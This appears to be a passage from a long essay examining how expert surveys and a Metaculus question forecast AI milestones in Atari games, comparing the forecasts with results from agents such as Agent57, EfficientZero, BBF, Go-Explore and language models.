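| 2016 survey | "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" after 20 minutes of practice |
| Levermore | "Beat professionals at all Atari games" | "Win Atari with 20 minutes training" |
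| Alexander | "Beat the best human Atari players without game-specific knowledge" | "Beat human novices at 50% of Atari games after only 20 minutes of training" |

Alexander's version of the all-games milestone is much harder than the survey's, which compared AI with professional testers. The tester who set the human baseline had only two hours' practice per game, whereas the best human players have had years. An agent that beat the Skiing baseline by 1% has almost certainly not beaten the best Skiing players. Alexander may therefore be right about the milestone he describes but wrong about the one the researchers were asked about.

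Levermore's "professionals" is closer to the original wording, but it also leaves out "game testers", and a reader could take it to mean people who play for a living. Neither writer necessarily judged the milestone by the short label in his table.

Alexander's verdict deserves little weight for other reasons too. He lists two other milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as achieved in his table grading the 2016 forecasts but as not achieved in his table grading the 2022 ones. Levermore also thanks Alexander for comments on a draft, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

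### How much the verdict matters to the score

Levermore used the Brier score, on which lower is better, as Brundage had for his own forecasts. The score requires one probability per milestone, but the respondents had given three dates, for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone being met. Levermore took the median dates and used the highest probability whose date had passed after five and a half years. If even the 10% date had not passed, he used 10%.

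For the all-games milestone, the median dates were 5, 10 and 15 years. After five and a half years the forecast had passed its 10% date but not its 50% date, so it counts as 10%. Its contribution to the total depends on the verdict:

unmet: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

met: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

Changing the verdict adds 0.80 to Levermore's total, which is divided by 32, so the average rises by 0.025. For the 20-minute milestone, the median dates were 2, 5 and 10 years, so the forecast counts as 50% and scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met.

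Levermore's *Scoring forecasts* originally gave an average score of 0.19. Two days later he changed two verdicts, and the edited summary gives 0.21, though the body still has the older figure. Applying his rounding rule to his table reproduces both numbers, 0.1875 before the edit and 0.2125 after it. The StarCraft change had no effect because that forecast counted as 50%, which scores the same either way. The whole rise came from the milestone on explaining a machine's moves, whose forecast had counted as 10%. Changing the verdict on the all-games milestone would raise the average by the same amount, to 0.2375.

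Rounding down makes little difference overall, though Levermore worried that it treated the experts unfairly. Drawing straight lines between each forecast's three dates, instead of rounding, gives an average of about 0.22, or 0.24 if the all-games milestone is counted as met.

Whether 0.21 is a good score is less clear. Levermore considered it fairly good, because the experts would have done worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones and got 0.31, which he took as a slight sign that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But a forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. With the all-games milestone counted as met, a similar forecaster giving each a 34% chance would score 0.23 and beat the experts'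 0.24. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew in 2016 how many milestones labs would reach, but it suggests that the experts' skill lay mostly in guessing the overall pace.

The Atari verdicts matter more to one of Levermore's other conclusions, that AI had progressed more slowly in game playing than the experts expected. Seven of the milestones are about winning games: the two Atari ones, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Go, poker and a randomly chosen computer game. By his rounded probabilities, the experts expected 2.7 of the seven to be met by early 2023, and he counted only poker as met. Counting the all-games Atari milestone would raise his count to two, and counting both Atari milestones would raise it to three. The shortfall therefore depends largely on two verdicts that he does not explain in the post.

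Alexander's summary changes less if Agent57 met the all-games milestone in 2020. He found that the experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and concluded that they had no consistent bias. Agent57 would add one more milestone that arrived sooner than expected, six years before the median date of 2026.

### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022. It contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML the year before, and 738 people, or 17%, responded. According to Alexander, only 45 of them had taken part in 2016. The Atari questions were unchanged except for the word "initially" in the note on Frostbite.

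The median respondent gave both milestones a 50% chance of being met by 2027, five years after the survey. For the all-games milestone, that date is seven years after DeepMind announced Agent57, and the survey went out more than two years after the announcement.

The median date for the all-games milestone barely changed between the surveys, from 2026 in 2016 to 2027 in 2022, but the other answers suggest that this stability reflects a preference for round numbers of years rather than consistent forecasts. In Alexander's table of the 2022 medians, 16 of the 32 milestones are exactly five years away and another six are exactly ten. In Levermore's table of the 2016 medians, 15 are exactly ten years away and four are exactly five. Eight milestones moved from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, including the all-games milestone, assembling any LEGO set, and composing a song that listeners could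 not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift.

Respondents therefore seem to have treated beating the testers at Atari as a typical problem of medium difficulty. Nothing in their answers suggests they knew a laboratory claimed to have solved it.

The 2022 respondents made similar mistakes about other milestones. Their median forecast for poker was five years, although the 2016 median of three years had been exactly right if one counts Pluribus in 2019. Their median for writing simple Python programs such as quicksort was 2025, but Alexander dates that milestone to 2021.

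### The 2023 survey and the one after it

The third survey, in October 2023, was far larger. The organisers invited everyone who had published the year before at six venues, rather than a random half of those who had published at two, and 2,778 people responded (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (preprint January 2024, journal article October 2025) covers this survey and the one from 2022. The organisers kept every task from the earlier surveys, whether or not they thought somebody had already achieved it. This made results comparable across years, but it also meant asking researchers to predict things that may already have happened.

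AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports around 250 estimates for each task, compared with 38 for the all-games question in 2016. Small samples are therefore a less plausible explanation for odd results than they were in the earlier survey.

The group forecast gave both Atari milestones at least a 50% chance within ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows the exact 50% dates only as points on a chart. The all-games milestone is 22nd of the 39 tasks on the chart, which are ordered from soonest to latest. Respondents expected it later than the 20-minute milestone, a convincing Taylor Swift song, and an AI that could improve an open-source language model on its own.

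The appendix also compares the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who gave dates, using a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest answers. The table below shows the results for the seven game milestones alongside the earlier medians, taken from Levermore for 2016 and Alexander for 2022.

| Milestone | 2016 median (years away) | 2022 median (years away) | Change from 2022 to 2023, in years | Confidence interval |
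|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | 10 | 5 | 0.4 further away | 2.7 further to 1.8 nearer |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 5 | 5 | 1.6 nearer | 0.4 further to 3.6 nearer |
| Random computer game | 10 | 10 | 2.4 nearer | 1.5 further to 6.3 nearer |
| Go with limited practice | 8.5 | 10 | 1.6 nearer | 1.6 further to 4.7 nearer |
| StarCraft 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 further away | 1.8 further to 0.9 nearer |
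| Angry Birds | 4 | 2 | 0.2 nearer | 0.6 further to 1.1 nearer |
| World Series of Poker | 3 | 5 | 1.0 nearer | 1.4 further to 3.5 nearer |

None of these changes is statistically significant; the p-values for the two Atari questions are 0.70 and 0.10. Over the same period the group forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, a significant change. The researchers were clearly willing to revise their views after ChatGPT came out, but their expectations about Atari barely moved.

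To check that adding four venues had not distorted the results, the organisers compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with everyone else. On most tasks the two groups' 50% dates were within about half a year of each other, and on the 20-minute question they were 0.13 years apart. On the all-games question they were 4.5 years apart, the largest gap for any task. The next largest was 1.3 years, for telephone banking. The appendix table does not indicate which group's date was earlier, so it is unclear from these figures whether the researchers closest to this kind of work were better informed. But the gap suggests that something about this question divided respondents in a way that the others did not.

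AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results, which were published in September 2026. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The 50% date for HLMI had moved again, to 2042. Portfolio's coverage concentrates on HLMI and the risk of human extinction, and does not make clear whether the survey still included the Atari questions. If it did, respondents were giving dates for the all-games milestone almost five years after Agent57.

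### Why respondents kept giving future dates

The simplest explanation is that most respondents did not know about Agent57. As in 2016, respondents got tasks at random, whatever their specialty. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so many had joined the field after the announcement. People in industry, where Agent57 was built, were also less likely to respond, doing so at about 61% of the rate their share of non-respondents would suggest. Someone who had lost track of Atari research would have had no reason to change their estimate between 2022 and 2023, which fits the results.

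The question may also have misled respondents. Its background note cites two papers from 2015 and mentions only the original DQN, though the word "initially" hints that later agents did better on games like Frostbite. A respondent who knew nothing else would reasonably have concluded that the problem was still open, particularly when the survey asked how many years it would take.

Some respondents may have known about Agent57 and applied a stricter standard, as Levermore probably did. They could have wanted every game on the console, or stronger human opponents than a tester with two hours' practice. This could also explain the 4.5-year gap between the two groups of authors, if one group tended to read "all" more literally. But a strict reading does not easily explain an answer of five years, because the survey asked only when the task would be feasible. A respondent in 2022 who knew about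 Agent57 and still put the 50% chance five years away would have had to believe that DeepMind probably could not extend it to the remaining games even with several more years of research. Some may have believed that, but it was probably not the typical view.

Alexander prefers a third explanation, that people choose a number of years for the impression it gives. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away whenever they are made. Similarly, "five years" suggests that a problem is hard but that researchers will probably solve it, which sounds equally reasonable in 2016 and in 2022. Between the two surveys, every date would have moved six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years, and none would have moved if they had kept to fixed dates. Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between the two.

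The two Atari questions are at opposite ends of this range. The 20-minute date moved by the full six years, from 2021 to 2027, as Platt's Law would predict, while the all-games date moved by only one. A constant distance therefore does not explain the all-games answer, but a preference for round numbers does, since the typical answer went from ten years away to five.

Alexander also considered whether the already-achieved milestones were an unfair trick, since respondents might have assumed they had misunderstood them and given a future date. He tested this with five milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT met three months after the 2022 survey closed. Nobody had achieved these when the survey ran, so they were not trick questions, but a good forecaster would have given a date in the very near future. He reports that the researchers predicted five, four, five, ten and nine years,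 much like their answers for everything else.

This shows that respondents gave distant dates even when there was no trick, so the trick is not needed to explain the Atari answers, though it isn't ruled out. Failing to foresee ChatGPT is much more forgivable than not knowing about a result from two years earlier, and the two mistakes could have different causes. A few respondents did answer zero for milestones that labs had already reached, so at least some understood that they could.

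*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. This bias does not explain the late dates that surveys gave for Atari, since optimists should have given early ones.

Lack of awareness and a habit of giving round numbers together explain most of the evidence, and stricter readings of the milestone probably explain some individual answers. The organisers could have separated these explanations by first asking respondents whether they thought anyone had already reached the milestone and, if not, what was still missing. Because they didn't, the 2027 date can't be used to support Levermore and Alexander's verdicts, since it may come mainly from people who had never considered whether Agent57 had met the milestone.

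## Learning Atari games in twenty minutes of play

The second Atari milestone in the 2016 survey was to beat human novices on half the games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge. Levermore and Alexander both marked it unmet in 2023, and the published evidence supports them much better here than on the all-games milestone.

Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 decisions. This limit rules out Agent57, which trained on decades of play for each game, and nearly every other agent with a famous Atari score. Fan argues that an agent should count as superhuman only if it also learns faster than people, but his proposed limit of 200 million frames is still about 2,800 times the survey's.

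The closest results come from Atari 100k, a test that allows 100,000 decisions per game, or 111 minutes of play. This is 5.6 times the twenty minutes allowed in the survey. The test also covers only 26 games, and researchers compare its scores with the professional tester's, not a novice's.

### Getting more out of two hours

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, introduced the test along with SimPLe, an agent that learns an imitation of each game and practises inside it. A neural network predicts the next screen and any points from the last four screens and an action. SimPLe trains in this imitation, then plays the real game for 6,400 decisions to collect new screens, which improve the predictions. It goes through this cycle 15 times and makes about 15 million decisions in the imitation, or roughly 150 for every real one.

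Small errors build up when a network predicts from its own predictions. SimPLe therefore practises in stretches of only 50 decisions, a little over three seconds, and starts each one from a real screen. It also stops training the network on any pixel already predicted with more than 97% confidence. Otherwise, most of the training would go to the background rather than to small objects such as the ball in Pong.

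SimPLe learned faster than earlier agents but played badly by human standards. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, lists SimPLe's human-normalised scores on many games. On the first nine, from Alien to Beam Rider, they range from 0.2% to 59%, with a median of 5%. Kaiser and colleagues found that the best of five runs beat the human average on six of the 26 games. Other researchers soon retuned Rainbow, the 2017 agent, to learn from little play, and it did as well as SimPLe, with each agent ahead on 13 games, so the imitation game was not essential to the early gains.

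*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which adapts MuZero to learn from little play. EfficientZero also learns a model of the game, but its model predicts changes in a compact internal description of the situation rather than the whole screen. Before each move, the agent uses the model to explore many possible sequences of actions, following the promising ones further. Its mean score was 190% and its median 116%, and it beat the human baseline on 14 of the 26 games. No earlier agent had passed 100% on both averages with two hours of play. DQN, with 500 times as much play, had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games. EfficientZero's scores come from only three training runs per game, so the count of 14 could easily be off by one or two.

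*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduced BBF, a descendant of DQN that does not plan. BBF updates its network eight times per decision, where DQN updated once every four decisions, so it makes 32 times as many updates for the same amount of play. Networks updated this often tend to overfit to their earliest experiences. To counter this, every 40,000 updates BBF resets the later layers to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. The network then relearns from all the experience the agent has stored.

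The resets let BBF use a much larger network than its predecessors. After each reset, it first learns from longer runs of real rewards, which is quick but imprecise, and then shifts to shorter ones. BBF also trains by predicting its own future internal descriptions of the screen, and removing this step lowered performance substantially. BBF took about six to ten hours per game on one graphics processor, while EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores.

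The BBF paper is subtitled "human-level Atari with human-level efficiency". The claim is based on the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. BBF's interquartile mean was above 100% of the human baseline, but the agent beat that baseline on 12 of the 26 games, two fewer than EfficientZero. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that no agent had reached human level on all 26 without far more than two hours of play.

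### The results of 2026

Researchers were still using the test in 2026. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined BBF with MeanQ, a 2022 method that trains several networks and averages their estimates so that some of the errors cancel out. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, consists of five BBF networks. To save computing time, they used two updates per decision for every agent instead of BBF's usual eight. MeanQ-BBF had an interquartile mean of 96%, compared with 84% for BBF, and scored higher on 15 games. A single enlarged network, slightly bigger than the five together, scored only 72%, so increasing size alone made BBF worse.

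Their table gives each agent's average score on every game, so the figures for the last three agents below can be calculated from it. The EfficientZero figures come from its developers.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games above the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 190% | 116% | 14 of 26 |
| MeanQ | 2022 | 73% | 33% | 8 of 26 |
| BBF, two updates per decision | 2023 | 197% | 73% | 9 of 26 |
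| MeanQ-BBF, two updates per decision | 2026 | 200% | 76% | 10 of 26 |

The mean scores are high because a few games suit these agents. MeanQ-BBF scores 917% on Demon Attack, 704% on Boxing and 638% on Breakout, but 3% on Seaquest and almost nothing on Private Eye. Its improvement over BBF is also modest given that it took eight times the computing time. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect more updates to help MeanQ-BBF, as they helped BBF, but did not test this. MeanQ-BBF has therefore not been shown to beat the full 2023 version of BBF.

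Other new agents are further behind. *NASDAQ* (2026) presents one that beats the human baseline only on Boxing among the first nine of the 26 games (Alien to Chopper Command). In the same comparison, DreamerV3, a well-known agent that learns a model of its environment, also beats the baseline only on Boxing, while BBF beats it on Boxing, Assault and Breakout. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also compares agents on the 26 games after 100,000 decisions, and counts how many games each one plays above human level. Most of this work aims to raise scores within two hours of play and reports little about what an agent can do in 20 minutes.

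### Scores near the twenty-minute mark

Kaiser and colleagues tested SimPLe with 20,000 decisions, about 22 minutes of play, which is very close to the survey's limit, and called the results "poor". With 50,000 decisions, or 56 minutes, SimPLe was almost as good as with 100,000.

BBF learns faster than several recent agents. Schwarzer and colleagues tracked a weakened version, with two updates per decision and the emulator's sticky actions switched on. By 50,000 decisions, it had a higher interquartile mean than those agents reached after twice as much play without sticky actions. One of them, IRIS, had beaten the human baseline on ten of the 26 games.

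Neither agent would be likely to reach the milestone if the tester stands in for the novice. Half of 26 games is 13, and the full version of BBF reached only 12 after 111 minutes. Agents seldom play better after a fifth of their practice than at the end, so BBF would almost certainly have fallen short at 20 minutes. EfficientZero had one game to spare, but it would be very unlikely to keep that lead with 82% less practice.

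The choice of human opponent is therefore decisive, because a true novice might be far weaker than the tester.

### How good is a novice?

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, collected some of the first systematic data on how people learn these games. They recruited 127 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person a game they had never played. The games were Frostbite and Venture, on which people did better than an improved DQN, and Amidar and Stargunner, on which they did worse. The researchers told participants only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. Participants had to play for at least 15 minutes and earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 based on their scores.

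People played better than random within the first minute. Within 15 minutes they reached the tester's level on three of the four games and had made good progress toward it on Amidar. These curves somewhat overstate the players' skill, because each point shows a person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average over about 20 games. The data therefore don't establish that a typical novice would match the tester's average after 15 minutes, but they do suggest that someone who has practised for 20 minutes is much harder to beat than a first-time player.

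Frostbite shows the size of the difference. The agents' scores in this table come from Feigenbaum and colleagues, who ran both agents with two updates per decision.

| Frostbite player | Practice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | 74 |
| Novices, first game | none | 356 |
| Novices, first game after watching a good player | one video of 86 seconds | 1,144 |
| Novices, first game after reading the manual | none | 1,848 |
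| Novices, normal play | about 5 minutes | about 1,000 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 111 minutes | 1,955 |
| BBF | 111 minutes | 2,419 |
| Professional tester | 2 hours | 4,335 |

BBF scored 2,419 points, which is 55% of the tester's level. This is a large advance on the agents Lake and colleagues examined in 2016, one of which had reached under 3.5% after two hours. BBF's score is almost seven times what a person gets on a first attempt, but BBF took 111 minutes to reach it. Its results also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,468 points across five runs.

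The survey gives the agent 20 minutes of practice but doesn't specify how much the novices get. On Frostbite, novices would play at about 7% of the tester's level with no practice, about 22% after five minutes, and might be close to 100% after the same 20 minutes as the agent. If novices were at 22% on every game, MeanQ-BBF, after 111 minutes, would beat them on 21 of the 26 games, compared with ten if they played as well as the tester. This is a rough illustration, since Frostbite's proportions probably don't carry over to other games. On Seaquest, for example, the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues observed averaged 156 points, less than 1% of the tester's level, while MeanQ-BBF scores 1,524.

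The manual is a related problem, because reading it multiplied the novices' first scores on Frostbite by five. A novice with a manual has information about the game that the agent was not allowed under the survey's terms, although people who buy a game normally get a manual.

Tsividis and colleagues also tried to find out why people learn so fast. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite so that players could not recognise them, and first scores were similar (417 against 356, a difference well within chance). They concluded that knowing what particular objects are helps little, and that people rely on more general expectations, for instance that objects persist and are worth exploring. The evidence is limited because the water, ice floes and igloo, which a player most needs to understand, remained clearly visible. But if the conclusion is right, removing familiar pictures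 from a game would not make a comparison with people much fairer to an agent that starts from scratch.

### Half of which games?

The 26 games are easier to learn than the rest, because Kaiser and colleagues picked only games on which SimPLe or Rainbow had done better than random play within 100,000 decisions. This made sense for comparing learning methods, since a game on which every method fails doesn't help much in telling them apart, but it makes the 26 games a poor sample for a question about half of all Atari games.

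EfficientZero beat the tester on 14 games, which is 54% of the 26 in the test but only 25% of the standard 57. To win on at least half of the 57, it would also have to beat the tester on 15 of the other 31. That seems unlikely, because Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on 29 of the games outside the test and found them significantly harder.

The same experiment eases a different worry, that researchers had tuned their methods to the 26 games, which were public and on which BBF's designers had tried many variations. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on the 29 unfamiliar games, and BBF was about as competitive with DQN on those games as on the original 26. Sticky actions did not significantly hurt its performance either.

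BBF does not seem to break the survey's rule against game-specific knowledge in any way that matters, because it uses the same settings for every game and learns each one from scratch. A language model that had read about Atari games would be harder to judge under that rule.

### How fast the necessary play was falling

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, estimated the trend. He fixed a level of performance, such as DQN's median over 57 games, and looked up in published training curves how many frames each later agent had needed to reach it. An agent that needs half the frames is twice as efficient:

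sample efficiency = 1 / frames needed to reach the chosen score

The sample efficiency of matching DQN's performance doubled about every 11 months. When measured against three stronger agents instead, the doubling time ranged from 10 to 18 months. Over the same years, the most ambitious projects increased their training from 200 million to 90 billion frames per game, doubling it about every seven months. The amount of training in these projects therefore grew faster than efficiency.

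Dorner was cautious about his own trend. Progress was uneven, with little in 2016, and he found no improvement on the full set of 57 games in 2020. Some of the gains at small allowances of play came from retuning. Rainbow became more than ten times as efficient on a smaller set of games after researchers changed its settings, mostly by updating the network more often, and he pointed out that such gains run out. If the trends for some robot-control tasks had continued, agents would soon have been learning from a single observation, which is almost certainly impossible.

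DQN used 200 million frames in February 2015. On the Atari trend, with sample efficiency doubling every 11 months, an agent at the end of 2021 would have needed about 1.1 million frames to match it, or just over five hours of play. DQN had outscored professional testers on 47% of its games, so matching it would roughly meet the performance standard in the survey's milestone, with testers in place of novices. The projected play time was still about 16 times the milestone's twenty minutes.

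The trend held fairly well through BBF in May 2023. At 11 months per doubling, efficiency should have improved by a factor of about 500 since DQN. Schwarzer and colleagues give two comparisons for BBF after about two hours of play. In one, it roughly matches DQN after 500 times as much training, and in the other, it matches DQN after 256 hours, or nearly 140 times as much. These imply doubling times of about 11 and 14 months, both within Dorner's range. The comparison with his trend isn't exact, because Schwarzer and colleagues used the interquartile mean over 55 games and Dorner used the median over 57.

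If the trend had continued at either rate, an agent would have needed only 20 minutes of play to reach the same level by about August 2025 or April 2026. The 2026 results above neither show nor refute this, because they come from agents tested at 100,000 decisions. However, MeanQ-BBF's small gain over BBF after three years suggests that the field has not become several times more efficient.

### The verdict for 2021 and for now

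The median respondent in 2016 expected an even chance of the milestone by 2021, and the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues put it around the start of 2023. The evidence suggests that it had not been met by either date. At the end of 2021, the best published agent needed 111 minutes to beat the tester on barely half of 26 comparatively easy games. Because the survey asked about feasibility, what a leading laboratory could have done by the end of 2022 also matters. BBF, published a few months later, still fell short of the tester's scores with more than five times the permitted practice.

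The main defense of the forecasters is that "novices" meant people playing a game for the first time. A good agent of 2021 might have beaten such people on half the games after 20 minutes of play, but no published result shows this, and SimPLe's poor scores after 22 minutes in 2019 are a reason to doubt it.

For 2026 the answer depends more on how the milestone is read. If the novices also get 20 minutes, the milestone is probably still unmet. Only Frostbite and Amidar appear in both the study of human learning and Atari 100k, and on both games people seem to overtake today's agents well before the agents have had their two hours. If the novices get no practice, a laboratory could plausibly meet the milestone on the 26 Atari 100k games, and perhaps on the full set, but this is a guess based on agents' scores after much longer play.

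Settling the question would take little money or computing. Schwarzer and colleagues report that training the weakened BBF for 40,000 decisions uses half of a graphics processor for an hour. At that rate, a single processor could complete five runs of 18,000 decisions on each of the 57 games in less than three days. Recruiting twenty novices per game, at the rates Tsividis and colleagues paid, would cost at most about $4,600. The question probably remains open because researchers already had a standard test at 100,000 decisions and had little interest in answering it.

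## Montezuma's Revenge in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Forecasters have also predicted when AI will reach an Atari milestone that allows 100 hours of practice instead of 20 minutes. It is one of four tests in a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. Metaculus combines the predictions into a community forecast. It also scores participants on accuracy, which encourages them to update their forecasts as news comes in (The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*).

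Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would build and publicly announce such a system. An earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets out the terms. A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test, in which it converses well enough to seem human, at the standard of a contest award called the Loebner Silver Prize;
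- score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which checks common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn Montezuma's Revenge "based on just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

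Each test should be easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during a game. Unlike the 2016 survey, the question has a procedure for settling disputes. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is normally enough to resolve the question, but if people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

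A hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames, or 50 times the tester's practice. The 24 rooms make up the game's first level, an underground pyramid that *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) maps in full. Visiting all of them, including the treasure room where the level ends, is harder than finishing the level, because a player can finish after visiting as few as 15. The terms don't specify whether the system has to visit every room in a single game or can count rooms from different games.

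### A game with almost no rewards

Metaculus wanted to define general AI using established benchmarks, and Montezuma's Revenge was the usual test of exploration. The Montezuma's Revenge condition links to the Metaculus question *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019.

To earn its first points, an agent must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this sequence, and Lintunen and Machado put its length at about 70 decisions.

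*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that planning programs that search through possible moves inside the emulator also score nothing, because the game has too many possible situations. Agents with curiosity bonuses did better, averaging up to around 11,500 points, but only one had finished the first level, in 10% of its runs.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber's AI laboratory suspected that curiosity bonuses had two weaknesses. The first, which they called detachment, arises because the bonus fades as places become familiar. An agent that explores half of one maze and then wanders into another has nothing to draw it back to the first, and its network may have forgotten the way. The second, derailment, affects agents that try to return to a distant place. They have to repeat a long series of precise moves while also making random ones to explore, and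 the random moves can ruin the attempt.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places and the routes to them. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that look identical at that size as one place. It then picks a place from the archive, returns there without random moves, and explores by taking 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one. New places go into the archive, and a shorter or higher-scoring route replaces an old one. This exploration phase doesn't use a neural network.

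The resulting routes work only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way each time. In a second phase, a network therefore learns to play under random delays and sticky actions, using ten recorded routes as demonstrations. It starts near the end of a route, learns to match the recorded score from there, then works back to the beginning.

In the first phase, 57 of 100 runs finished level one, with each run lasting 1.2 billion frames. The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert. Agent57 averaged about a quarter of the expert's score.

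In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. The researchers discarded these routes before training the networks. An agent using the bug can get a high score without entering another room, so it makes sense that the Metaculus condition counts rooms instead of points.

The average of 43,763 came from the version without game-specific knowledge. Another version used hand-written code to read the character's position, the room and level numbers, and where the character had found its keys. That version averaged 666,474 points, and its best run scored over 18 million, more than ten times the human world record.

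Both versions returned to earlier places in the game by restoring saved emulator states. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because many practical systems train in simulators and only have to cope with randomness afterwards. They accepted that other problems require randomness during training too, and proposed training a network to return to those places by playing, which their 2021 paper *First return, then explore* did. A Metaculus judge would have good reason to reject restored states, since reloading is not one of the game's standard controls.

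### The agents measured against the condition

The table compares three agents' playing time with the 100-hour limit. Go-Explore's figure is the average playing time its successful runs needed to finish the level, excluding the second phase.

| Agent | Play on this game | Multiple of 100 hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, without game knowledge (2019) | 640 million frames | 30 | 43,763 |
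| Agent57 (2020) | 100 billion frames | 4,630 | 9,352 |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 200 million frames | 9 | 4,187 |

None of them comes near the limit. Without restoring states, Go-Explore would also have had to simulate at least ten times as many steps, which would put its multiple in the hundreds.

Lintunen and Machado's agent Wayfarer is the most relevant recent result because it plays one ordinary game at a time, with sticky actions and no saved states. It learns skills, such as going right and down a ladder, that move it between parts of the game that are hard to travel between. It can choose a whole skill as a single decision, so reaching the first key takes a handful of decisions instead of 70. Skills it learned in the first room also worked in rooms it had never seen.

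Wayfarer's average score is 88% of the tester baseline, while Rainbow and IQN, two older agents, scored almost nothing with the same amount of play. But after nearly four hours of play, Wayfarer had seen only the first room. Since agents averaging 11,500 points seldom finished the level, Wayfarer probably doesn't explore all 24 rooms even after 926 hours.

Reaching the first few rooms is much quicker with an archive. *TopoExplore* (2026), which adds a preference for unexplored rooms surrounded by explored ones, reached the fifth room after 0.69 million frames, compared with 0.99 million for Go-Explore. If these are emulator frames, that is three to five hours of play. TopoExplore's advantage had faded by two million frames.

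All three agents would fail the language tests because they only produce joystick moves. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that Agent57 and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already satisfied the question in spirit. Together they showed skill at games and language, but the question requires a single system to do both.

### Language models at the controls

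Language models are the obvious candidates for the other three tests, but they play Atari games badly. According to *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026), two earlier studies, Atari-GPT and *TextAtari* (2025), found that models understand the scenes but struggle with consistent control and precise positioning. *TextAtari* tested small open models on 23 games.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 games. The model receives the rules, recent screens and the current screen, and replies with one to ten moves. The emulator pauses until the model responds, so slow answers are not penalised. Each run lasts 30 seconds of game time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best overall, but specialised agents trained on a single game came first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. In one set of runs, Gemini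 averaged 4.5 points on Breakout and lost at Fishing Derby by about eight points.

Fu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check 300 of the models' turns for errors. It found 106. The largest group, 41, involved misjudging how something was moving or where it would go, and only one involved the rules. On multiple-choice questions about motion, the best of the tested models scored 74% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93%, which suggests that newer models may already be much better at perceiving motion.

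This test gives little direct evidence about the Metaculus condition. The researchers avoided games with sparse feedback, and the 20 games do not include Montezuma's Revenge. Runs of 30 seconds also leave little time to learn. Keeping the full record of one run in the model's input can take more than 100,000 tokens, the units in which models process text and images. At that rate, 100 hours of play would take about 1.2 billion tokens. A longer record can also make play worse. With the full record, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing on 49% of its turns in the second half of Breakout runs, compared with 0.7% when it saw only selected moments.

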